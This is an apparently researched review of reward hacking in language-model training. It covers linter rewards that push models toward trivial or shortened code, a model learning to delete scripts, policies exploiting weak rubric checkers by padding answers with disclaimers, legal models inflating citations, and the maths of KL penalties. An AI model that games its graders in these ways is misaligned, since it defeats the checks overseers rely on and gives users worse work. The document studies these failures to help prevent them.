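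On the other two benchmarks, Pylint's lead was less than one point. With Dream-Coder, it was 1.8 points on HumanEval and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers used one random seed, so some of these small differences could be due to chance.

The experiment does show that training on Pylint's score alone need not destroy a model's ability to write working programs, but the result depended on the other settings. In some runs, Ouyang and colleagues revealed part of the correct solution during training. When they revealed three-quarters of its tokens, chosen at random, the model trained on Pylint scored only 32.1 on HumanEval, while the model trained on tests with the same proportion revealed scored 53.3.

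Adding Pylint to the tests did not help DiffuCoder either. A reward that summed the tests, the Pylint score and the two simplest checks gave 54.1 on HumanEval, about the same as tests alone, and reduced the LiveCodeBench score from 14.9 to 10.8. The total reward rose during training mostly because the model quickly met the easy conditions, while the part that came from the tests hardly increased.

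### Code that people preferred

Robeyns and Aitchison based 50% of their reward on the quality formula, 30% on unit tests and 20% on the format of the answer. They trained three small models on 200 Python problems and compared each with a version trained without the quality formula.

| Model | Quality score, without → with | Tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
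| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

To check for reward hacking, the researchers then asked expert annotators to choose the higher-quality solution in pairs from the two versions of Qwen, without telling them which version wrote which. Few such studies have done this. The annotators preferred the version trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Its code was also shorter on average.

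In one published pair, the solution from the ordinary version imports the math module without using it. The other solution has no unused import, includes type annotations and handles an empty list at the start. Such differences are easy to see, so tidiness may explain part of the preference. But the preferred version also passed more tests, so its code was probably better in substance too.

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness. That is true of the two larger models, but the smallest passed fewer tests than its counterpart. The reward formula could lead to this result, because an empty code block would earn the full 0.5 for quality and, if the format check accepted it, another 0.2. That total of 0.7 is more than both the 0.64 that a correct program earns with one medium-severity finding and the average of 0.631 that the smallest model had reached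 by the end of training. The paper does not report any empty answers.

### Why some models did not collapse

Ouyang and colleagues computed the Pylint score only for code that Python could parse. This check excludes broken code but not trivial code such as "print(0)", so it can't explain why their models kept writing real programs.

Model size probably matters. Yao and colleagues varied only the size of the model. After training on analysis alone, their 0.5B model lost more than three-quarters of its working programs on the algorithm problems, the 3B model about 7% and the 7B model about 4%. Robeyns and Aitchison's smallest model was also their only one to lose correctness, and Ouyang and colleagues' models have about seven billion parameters. A larger model can often add the missing type labels to a program that already works, but for a very small one it may be much easier to shorten the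 program until no warnings remain.

A model's size doesn't guarantee that it will avoid this problem. The 3B model lost over 40% of its working programs on SecCodePLT+ under the same reward, and Zhang and colleagues' examples of deleted scripts include some by GPT-4o, which is far larger than any of these models.

Short training may also have helped. Ouyang and colleagues trained on each problem only once, with a low learning rate, so training may have ended well before their models reached a degenerate optimum. They also limited each program to 256 tokens, which left little room for the padding that Pylint's formula rewards.

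The effect of their KL penalty is harder to assess. They replaced the reference model with the current policy every 64 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy could change but not how far it could move from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues also used a KL penalty, and their model still learned to delete scripts. None of these studies varied the parsing check, the length of training or the penalty while keeping everything else fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

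### Fewer warnings without better code

Many attempts to improve AI-written code with static analysis send the analyser's findings back to the model and ask for a revision. Most such attempts don't use reinforcement learning. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving code and found that only 70 had measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted. In one study described in the review, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the security analyser CodeQL. In another, effectively empty output received a perfect score for maintainability.

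Kadam also ran new experiments. In the analyser loop, a model received up to three findings from Pylint and two security tools in each round and revised its program. The loop kept a revision only if it had fewer findings and passed the example tests in the prompt. For comparison, the model wrote four separate programs, and a ranking procedure took those that passed the example tests and chose the one with the fewest weighted findings. Each method could call the model at most four times.

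The table shows maintainability issues per thousand lines, counted by an analyser that uses findings from the same tools. It also shows ratings from a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, for readability and maintainability on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Issues: one attempt | Issues: best of four | Issues: loop | Rating: one attempt | Rating: best of four | Rating: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
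| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop removed more than 60% of the issues on every model, far more than choosing the best of four attempts did. But the judge rated the loop's code below the best of four on all four models. The judge rated the loop's code above a single attempt on three of the four, so the loop did not generally make code worse. The loop's advantage over the best of four was almost entirely in the analysers' own counts. Human raters found no clear difference between the two methods.

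Security methods showed a similar gap. Kadam tested 29 of them on Gemma 4 31B, again comparing them with the best of several attempts. Twenty-three reduced the number of flaws that a rule-based detector found, but only six increased the share of programs that were both secure and working.

In one experiment, which closely resembles REAL, Kadam trained the two Gemma models by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed the tests and had no findings. The best of four programs from the trained models had about a third fewer issues than the best of four from the untrained ones. The judge's ratings barely changed for the larger model (4.48 to 4.51) and rose slightly for the smaller one (4.27 to 4.44). The models' success rate on contest problems published after their training data ended did not change measurably. With tests in the reward, training on linter findings did not make the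 code degenerate, but it reduced findings much more than it raised the judge's ratings.

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models develop real software projects over many rounds of changes. For the tasks the models completed, they compared the models' code with what the projects' own programmers had written. Fifteen models did better than the programmers on Pylint's score more often than not, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, a formula based partly on the number of separate paths through the code.

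Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have learned explicit, local conventions better than good overall structure. Their study can't show that linter rewards are the reason, because the companies that trained these models don't disclose everything they rewarded. The maintainability index is also another formula, and the empty output in Kadam's review got a perfect score on it.

The benchmark's main measure of maintainability is harder to satisfy with trivial code. Each model has to build on its own earlier work for up to 20 rounds, so badly organised code should make later changes harder. After each round, the benchmark checks which of the project's tests pass. Most of the models completed fewer than a quarter of the projects without breaking something that had worked before.

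## What happens when a professional checklist is the reward?

When the reward is a professional checklist, a language model usually checks each answer. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a number. A model does this because parsing, which lets a linter find an unused import, can't determine whether a legal memo explains the client's main risk.

Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that allows for negative weights, which mark criteria describing faults. If *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 when the checker finds the criterion true of the answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

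*R* = (sum of *w* × *g* over positive criteria + sum of |*w*| × (1 − *g*) over negative criteria) / sum of all |*w*|

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

### Five criteria and a useless memo

Suppose a bakery asks for advice on a three-year contract to rent an oven. The contract limits the supplier's liability to £500 and renews for another three years unless the bakery gives notice 90 days before the term ends. A rubric for the review might have five criteria.

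| Criterion | Weight | Vague memo | Useful memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the limit on the supplier's liability | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses how the contract ends or renews | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends at least one change | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| States which country's law applies | 4 | Yes | No |
| Cites a clause that the contract does not contain | −6 | No | No |

The vague memo reads: "The contract limits the supplier's liability and includes terms on renewal. English law applies. We recommend changing any terms that do not suit your business." It scores 30/30, for a reward of 1. The useful memo warns that the supplier would owe only £500 if a faulty oven burned the bakery down, advises the owner not to sign until the limit is raised, and gives the last date for notice. It omits the governing law, so it scores 26/30, for a reward of 0.87.

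A blank page earns 6/30, or 0.2, for not citing a non-existent clause. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, avoids this by subtracting points for faults and dividing by the positive points alone, which gives the blank page 0. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same answers from an untrained model at 0.21 with HealthBench's formula and 0.47 with their own.

A careful lawyer would write stricter criteria, such as "explains that the bakery could recover no more than £500". *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which is a test for models rather than training data, has 500 legal tasks with 9,092 criteria written by qualified lawyers. Each criterion had to cover a single point that most readers could judge true or false, and each list had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer. Other experts reviewed the law and finance criteria and agreed with 93.9%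 of them. Their agreement is good evidence that the individual criteria are sound, but weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

PRBench's lawyers gave weights of 8 to 10 to criteria that an answer must meet to pass, but in a weighted sum, four optional details worth 2 or 3 points each can make up for missing one of them.

### Training against a weak checker and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared their rewards as in DeepSeek's method. The rubrics resemble professional checklists but came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics.

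In each field, the researchers trained a model once with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both checkers with a panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong checker agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of the weak checker's errors were undeserved credit, which it gave on 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones.

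The researchers tested the policy on 300 questions after every 25 training steps and calculated an exploitation rate. Of the criteria that the checker credits now but didn't credit at the previous test, the rate is the share, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. Let *N* be 1 for a newly credited criterion and 0 otherwise, and let *J* be 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. Then, summing over every criterion of every test question,

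exploitation rate = sum of *w* × *N* × *J* / sum of *w* × *N*

If the checker newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects 40 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

Under the weak checker, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

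The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the checker. Once real progress stops, the checker's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if they are no more frequent. A criterion can also count as new several times if the checker's verdict on it keeps changing. The rewards are clearer evidence. In medicine, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and finished at about 0.36. The weak checker's reward kept rising until the end or very near it.

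HealthBench scores followed the same pattern as the panel's results. Under the weak checker, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong checker, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. By these measures, even training with the weak checker improved the model overall, but the later part of that training made it worse.

Larger models were no less prone to the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak checker on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel rated the answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. With linter rewards, by contrast, larger models had usually kept more of their programs working.

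### What the checkers let through

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the checker gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. The researchers had language models describe and sort these errors, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the checker accepts some of them. If the bakery's rubric asked for the liability limit and its consequences, such a checker would pass a memo that only mentioned the limit.
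- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The checker credits something the answer only implies. It might read "consider the renewal terms" as a warning that the contract renews automatically.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The checker accepts a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. A paragraph about insurance might pass for one about liability.

The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the errors occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. As training went on, the policies benefited more often from mistakes that both checkers already tended to make, rather than discovering new exploits.

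Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write answers. They then measured how probable those same answers were without the rubric, using the average log-probability per token:

gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it

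The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the criteria, what it would write if it could see them. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. A trainer could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop, whereas relying on the checker's reward would have meant stopping at or near the end of the run.

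In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when its prompt included the criteria. The policies trained with the weak checker, answering without the criteria, never scored above 0.38 in medicine and 0.36 in science. The untrained model could already satisfy most of the criteria when given them. Because the criteria were hidden from it during training, mentioning anything that might be on the list would have been a sensible strategy, and the policies' answers did grow much longer.

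### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The strong checker applied the medical rubrics fairly accurately, so the run that used it is a good test of the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original and trained models' answers to 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

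The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives their average ratings before and after training, for the study's own medical questions and for those from HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
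| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

Training lengthened the model's average answer to the medical questions from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for what an answer should include, up from 27.6%, but its score on avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The trained model met 60.4% of the criteria for these, up from 25.6%.

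The drop in factual correctness is partly a result of length. The judges give a 5 for one or two errors and a 3 for three or four, so an answer nearly three times as long would get a lower mark even if the same proportion of its claims were false. As the policy met more of the presence requirements during training, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not tend to rise. The patient still reads more false claims, but the figures don't show that the model became less knowledgeable.

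The judges without rubrics also had criteria, because their instructions listed the qualities in the table and told them to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. The two sets of judgements therefore differ partly over how much brevity matters, which the generated rubrics hardly consider. No doctors compared the answers, and the researchers trained only once with each combination of field and checker. They also didn't retrain with more weight on errors, so they present the link between presence requirements and lower quality as a correlation.

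A judge without a rubric can miss serious faults too. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 850 Chinese legal questions with about 12,500 rubric items, gives an example involving a couple who divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home. A model's analysis of how they should divide their property got 76.5 out of 80 from a judge without the rubric and 49 from one that used it. The judge with the rubric caught a missing statute and a gap in the reasoning about whether a receipt was valid. Shi and colleagues chose the example to show the value of rubrics, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

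The disagreement was smaller with the stronger checker. In judgments made without rubrics, the overall rating fell after medical training by 2.3 points with the weak checker and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 points with the weak checker and 0.3 with the strong one. But even in science with the strong checker, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without rubrics.

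### Checklists that improved a model

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) used checklists to train a similar model and reported gains on all five of its benchmarks. Its checklists covered what users asked for in 130,000 real chatbot requests, rather than professional standards.

For each checklist, smaller models first answered the request with varying success. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then wrote criteria based on the ways an answer could fail and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100. The same model scored answers on each criterion 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a program could check a criterion exactly, such as whether a text contained three commas, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

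The two kinds of check could correct each other. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, one answer was a jumble of several languages. The program that checked for Spanish gave it full marks, and so did a general AI judge without a checklist. The model that graded answers against the checklist scored it 0 and a correct translation 95.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in a pair more probable relative to the worse. The starting model wrote two answers to each request, and the researchers used the checklist to determine which was better. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. For comparison, they trained the same model on pairs chosen using Skywork, a leading learned reward model.

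| Benchmark | Before | Checklists | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met, average) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

On the fifth benchmark, IFEval, checklist training raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while Skywork lowered it by about a point. The results support using checklists to teach a model to follow detailed instructions. They don't fully support the paper's title, because Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Checklists also gave mixed results on a version of the model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. On FollowBench, that version met all the constraints 51.7% of the time after checklist training, compared with 55.8% after training to imitate chatbot answers.

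Viswanathan and colleagues had also run into reward hacking. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They then added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100, that the answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and suit the context in tone. This requirement penalises the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics mostly ignored.

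The training method may have helped even more. Viswanathan and colleagues used the checklist only to compare pairs of answers that the starting model had already written. The policy could learn to prefer one ordinary answer to another, but its new answers were never scored, so it couldn't try out ways to raise its score. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies, by contrast, wrote new answers for scoring at every step. Viswanathan and colleagues left that kind of training for future work, so nobody knows whether it would have led a policy to exploit their checklists.

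In the paper's experiments, the way the checklists were written made a modest difference. When they were based on the request alone, without examples of failure, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8 and the IFEval average fell slightly. Checklist quality therefore probably explains some of the gains. The paper doesn't measure how much the extra requirement or the training method contributed.

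### What the evidence from law shows

Researchers have documented reward hacking in legal models, but with narrow rewards for citations and length. In a controlled experiment, *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) added a reward for citing real statutes to the model's main rewards and kept it fixed throughout training. The model was not much better at applying the law, but its citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46, and the average number of times it mentioned each correct, relevant statute rose from 1.21 to 4.87.

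The reward was a ratio, so repeating real citations could offset invented ones. An answer that cites two real statutes and an invented one is two-thirds authentic. If it cites each real statute five times, 10 of its 11 citations are authentic, but the invented one remains. Extra statements dilute the faults in Pylint's score in the same way.

In the second case, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model rewarded for surface features such as citation count and answer length. An answer that never reached a conclusion could score as high as one that reached the right conclusion. Every case name the trained model produced had the correct form, so checking the form alone would not have stopped it from getting credit for nonexistent cases. The paper recommends counting only citations found in a case-law database and adding a reward for the correct answer.

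Most training of legal models already includes an answer key, so empty answers earn less reward. *Unilaw-R1* (2025), for example, rewards an accurate final answer, the correct format, and legal validity as judged by a model. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) first checks the answer's format and looks for invented citations, then compares the cited sections with the correct ones only if the answer passes. *LegalEvolver* (2026) uses rubrics to reward a legal search agent for good queries, but also rewards the outcome and the format.

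Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) came closer to using a full professional checklist in *LexReward*. Working with legal experts, they divided the quality of a legal answer into style, content and reasoning, and wrote criteria for each. The style score measures how closely a text resembles 1,000 real Chinese judgments in features such as legal vocabulary, sentence length and the proportion of conjunctions. Like a reward for a target reading level, it is highest when the text matches the target, and it doesn't test whether the text makes sense.

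The rubrics often gave the same score to answers of different quality, so Cai and colleagues used them to rank answers from five models, trained reward models on the rankings, and used those for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy predicted the exact length of prison sentences in 56.7% of cases and got 89.8% of financial calculations right, compared with 46.8% and 81.8% for a model trained only on examples. These tests have answer keys, so the gains don't depend on how the rubrics define quality. The score for legal reasoning barely changed, from 56.0 to 56.4.

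The most direct test of legal rubrics as a reward is *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), in which Lv, Chen and colleagues trained two small models on 200 PLawBench cases and tested them on another 50. They were concerned that a plain weighted sum gives credit for a later step even when the step it depends on is missing. In the bakery's case, a memo could earn points for recommending a higher liability limit without having identified the existing one.

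Their alternative reduces a criterion's score according to how likely it is that its condition holds. If *p* is the checker's score for the criterion, *a* the probability that the condition is met, and λ the share of credit that remains when it isn't, the adjusted score for a criterion with one condition is

*q* = *p* × (*a* + (1 − *a*) × λ)

The researchers set λ to 0.2 for strong dependencies. If the checker scores the recommendation 0.9 but the identification of the existing limit only 0.1, the recommendation counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

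Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.2 on the legal test when trained with the adjusted reward and 68.4 with the plain sum. It scored 65.0 when any failed condition removed all credit, probably because a single mistake by the checker could then remove credit the answer deserved. The other policy, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results. A stronger model assigned the scores using the same kind of rubric, and the comparison includes no untrained model, so it shows which formula worked better but not whether training on legal rubrics improved the advice.

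A rubric may also cause problems if it accepts only one route to a good answer. *Autodata* (2026) describes a system that writes legal questions and rubrics for training a small model, with PRBench's legal tasks as the target. A second model reviews the rubrics and is instructed to look for criteria that require a particular case by name without accepting comparable ones. Under such a criterion, a lawyer who relied on an equally good precedent would lose points.

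None of these studies of legal rubrics reports a collapse, but most of them combine the rubrics with other rewards or use them indirectly. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues report asking lawyers to compare answers without the rubric. So it is unknown whether training directly on a full legal rubric would make answers longer and worse, as it did in medicine. Some legal tasks may be better protected against this because their conclusion, such as a prison sentence or a sum of damages, can be checked against an answer key, but the bakery's memo has no such key.

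## How far does a likelihood term prevent collapse?

Several of the trainers described so far tried to keep their policies close to ordinary work by rewarding outputs to which a reference model assigned high probability, or by penalizing the policy for moving away from that model. This kept Jaques and colleagues' melodies closer to real songs, but Zhang and colleagues' model learned to delete PowerShell scripts despite a KL penalty. For the KL penalty, a short calculation gives the policy that perfect training would reach, so a collapse can be traced either to that policy or to a failure to reach it.

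### The policy that the penalty aims for

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the reference model gives to an output *x*, π(*x*) the probability that the policy gives to it, and *r*(*x*) its reward. The KL divergence between the two models is

KL(π‖*p*) = sum over *x* of π(*x*) × log(π(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

It is zero when the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The trainer tries to maximise

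*J*(π) = average of *r*(*x*)/*c* under π − KL(π‖*p*)

where *c* is a positive number. A large *c* shrinks the reward, so the penalty matters more. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain which policy maximises this expression. The proof, in the form that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it, takes four steps:

1. Since *r*(*x*)/*c* is the logarithm of exp(*r*(*x*)/*c*), both parts fit under one sum: *J*(π) = sum of π(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*c*) / π(*x*)).
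2. The weights *p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*c*) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, gives a proper distribution, π\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*c*) / *Z*.
3. Putting π\* into the sum turns it into *J*(π) = log *Z* − KL(π‖π\*).
4. The policy cannot change log *Z*, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy.

The best policy is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*c*) and then rescaled. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the initial belief and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because a language model should write more than just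 the best sentence.

### Faulty, clean and empty

Suppose the reference model produces faulty work 60% of the time, clean work 39.9% and an empty output 0.1%. A badly designed rule reward gives these 0, 1 and 3 points. At *c* = 1, the weights are 0.60 × *e*⁰ = 0.60, 0.399 × *e*¹ ≈ 1.085 and 0.001 × *e*³ ≈ 0.020. They add up to about 1.705, so the empty output gets about 1.2% of the probability. The table also covers weaker penalties, and a reward that gives the empty output 1 point, the same as clean work.

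| Points for the empty output | *c* | Faulty | Clean | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 35.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15.2% | 74.6% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3% | 11.8% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 35.6% | 64.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16.9% | 82.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.7% | 97.1% | 0.2% |

When the empty output earns 3 points, a strong penalty leaves many faults uncorrected, while a weak one lets the empty output dominate. Even at the best compromise, *c* ≈ 0.53, only about 75% of the work is clean.

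When the empty output gets the same reward as clean work, both weights contain the same factor, exp(1/*c*), which cancels out of their ratio. Clean work stays 399 times as common as the empty output at every value of *c*, so the trainer can weaken the penalty until almost all the faults are gone.

The penalty can offset only a limited difference in reward. The empty output overtakes clean work when its extra reward exceeds *c* × log 399, or about 6*c*. If the extra reward is 2 points, this happens when *c* is below about 0.33.

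### Filtering once

A pass-or-fail rule multiplies the probability of every passing output by exp(1/*c*) and leaves the failing ones unchanged before rescaling. As *c* approaches zero, the failing outputs disappear and the passing ones keep their original proportions. In Korbak and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never curse, the ideal policy gives replies with curses probability zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all other replies the same. A designer could get the same distribution by discarding every reply that contains a curse and drawing another.

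In the earlier example of single-sentence texts, filtering once raised their share only slightly, but repeated filtering and retraining made them dominant. With a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model, the training target remains the result of a single filtering, however long training lasts. Likewise, ideal training on an all-or-nothing linter reward with this penalty would not change the ratio of empty programs to clean ones.

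The protection depends on keeping the reference model fixed. If the trainer replaces it with the current policy, the next round of training multiplies the weights by exp(*r*/*c*) again, so *k* complete rounds at *c* have the same effect as one round at *c*/*k*. In the three-output example with 3 points for the empty output, four rounds at *c* = 1 would raise its share from 0.1% to 88%. Short rounds, like those in Ouyang and colleagues' Pylint training, may end before the policy reaches each new optimum, which would slow the drift.

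### What the entropy term adds

The penalty has two parts:

−KL(π‖*p*) = average of log *p*(*x*) − average of log π(*x*)

The average of log *p*(*x*) rewards outputs that are probable under the reference model. The remaining term, including its minus sign, is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The entropy term makes an output less rewarding as the policy produces it more often.

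The Q version of Jaques and colleagues' melody generator used the likelihood bonus without the entropy term. Its reward for each note was log *p* + *r*/*c*. The best policy for such a reward is deterministic and always produces the output with the highest total. In the three-output example, that policy would always produce clean work at *c* = 1 and the empty output at *c* = 0.25.

The bare bonus has a further weakness because the probability of clean work is spread over many texts, while the empty output is a single text. Suppose the 39.9% of outputs that are clean are divided equally among 1,000 texts, and the faulty work is just as varied. Each clean text then has a probability of about 0.04%, less than the empty output's 0.1%. If clean and empty outputs both earn 1 point, the bare bonus makes the empty output the best choice at every value of *c*. The full KL penalty would keep clean work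 as a whole 399 times as common as the empty output.

Jaques and colleagues reduced the problem by sampling notes at random after training, with higher-valued notes more likely, instead of always playing the highest-valued one. Magenta's post explains that the missing entropy also led them to develop the Ψ and G versions.

Ordinary Q-learning values a note by its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. Ψ-learning replaces the value of the best continuation with the logarithm of the sum of exp(value) over all continuations. If two continuations are each worth 1, this term is 1 in Q-learning and log(*e* + *e*) ≈ 1.69 in Ψ-learning, so under Ψ-learning a note is worth more if it leaves more good options open. The policy plays each note with a probability proportional to exp(Ψ).

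In G-learning, the network learns only a correction, *G*, to the reference model, and the policy chooses a note with probability proportional to *p* × exp(*G*), where *p* is the note's probability under the reference model. Since Ψ = log *p* + *G*, Ψ-learning and G-learning have the same ideal policy. The trained networks only approximated that policy and produced noticeably different music.

The formula also helps explain why overlong repetitions almost disappeared. With the researchers' setting of *c* = 0.5, the 100-point penalty for an over-repeated note divides its weight by *e*²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, which is more than any difference in the reference model's probabilities could offset.

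### Seventeen rules for GPT-2

An early text experiment shows how far real training can fall short of the ideal. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) imposed 17 pass-or-fail rules, one at a time, on the small version of the language model GPT-2. Nine rules required a particular word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks". Four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics. The other four required a classifier to label the text as, for example, very positive.

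The researchers compared a plain reward, a reward with a KL penalty, and distribution matching, which trains the policy directly toward the filtered reference model. They also tried a reward equal to a text's probability under GPT-2 if the text passed the filter and zero otherwise.

- **Plain reward.** The policy soon satisfied the rules almost perfectly, but its texts repeated themselves. One that passed as very positive contained the words "quality performance performance performance".
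- **Probability as the reward.** Under the same rule, all 10,000 sampled texts were identical. The text was fluent, and began by thanking readers for supporting journalism.
- **KL penalty.** Two texts made up 7,978 of the 10,000 samples, and the more common one had the same opening about journalism. Across the 17 rules, this method satisfied the rules slightly more often than distribution matching, but training was less stable, and the samples lost much of their variety in five experiments.
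- **Distribution matching.** This method kept the most variety and stayed closest to GPT-2, but the policy was still breaking the rules some of the time when training ended.

The result for the KL penalty does not match the theory. With a pass-or-fail rule, the ideal policy keeps the original proportions among passing texts, and it is very unlikely that one text made up 44% of GPT-2's very positive writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one, and the second seems to have happened here.

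Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 could learn the target at all. They sampled a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained GPT-2 to imitate most of these, holding out the rest. The version that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of the texts it generated. Further training raised that figure, but by then the model was memorising its examples. A small network may be unable to write as GPT-2 does and also include a given word every time.

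### When the network cannot reach the target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty is dangerous when the network cannot represent the filtered model, because lowering *c* then tends to push the network toward a few passing outputs instead.

For example, suppose that one in every 1,000 of the reference model's texts passes a rule, that there are 1,000 equally likely passing texts, and that the network can learn only two policies. The varied policy passes 56% of the time and otherwise writes ordinary failing texts. The repetitive policy always writes the same passing text. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 3.2 for the varied policy and 13.8 for the repetitive one, a difference of 10.6. But the repetitive policy's average reward is 0.44 higher, so it becomes the better choice when *c* falls below 0.44/10.6, or about 0.04. A trainer who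 lowered *c* past that point to raise the pass rate from 56% to 100% would get a network that always writes the same text.

Distribution matching avoids this by swapping the order of the two models in the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The usual method minimises KL(π‖π\*), or reverse KL, which penalises the policy only slightly for leaving out most of what the target contains. Distribution matching minimises KL(π\*‖π), or forward KL, which is infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to something the target includes. The forward KL from the filtered model is log(1/0.56) ≈ 0.58 for the varied policy and infinite for the repetitive one.

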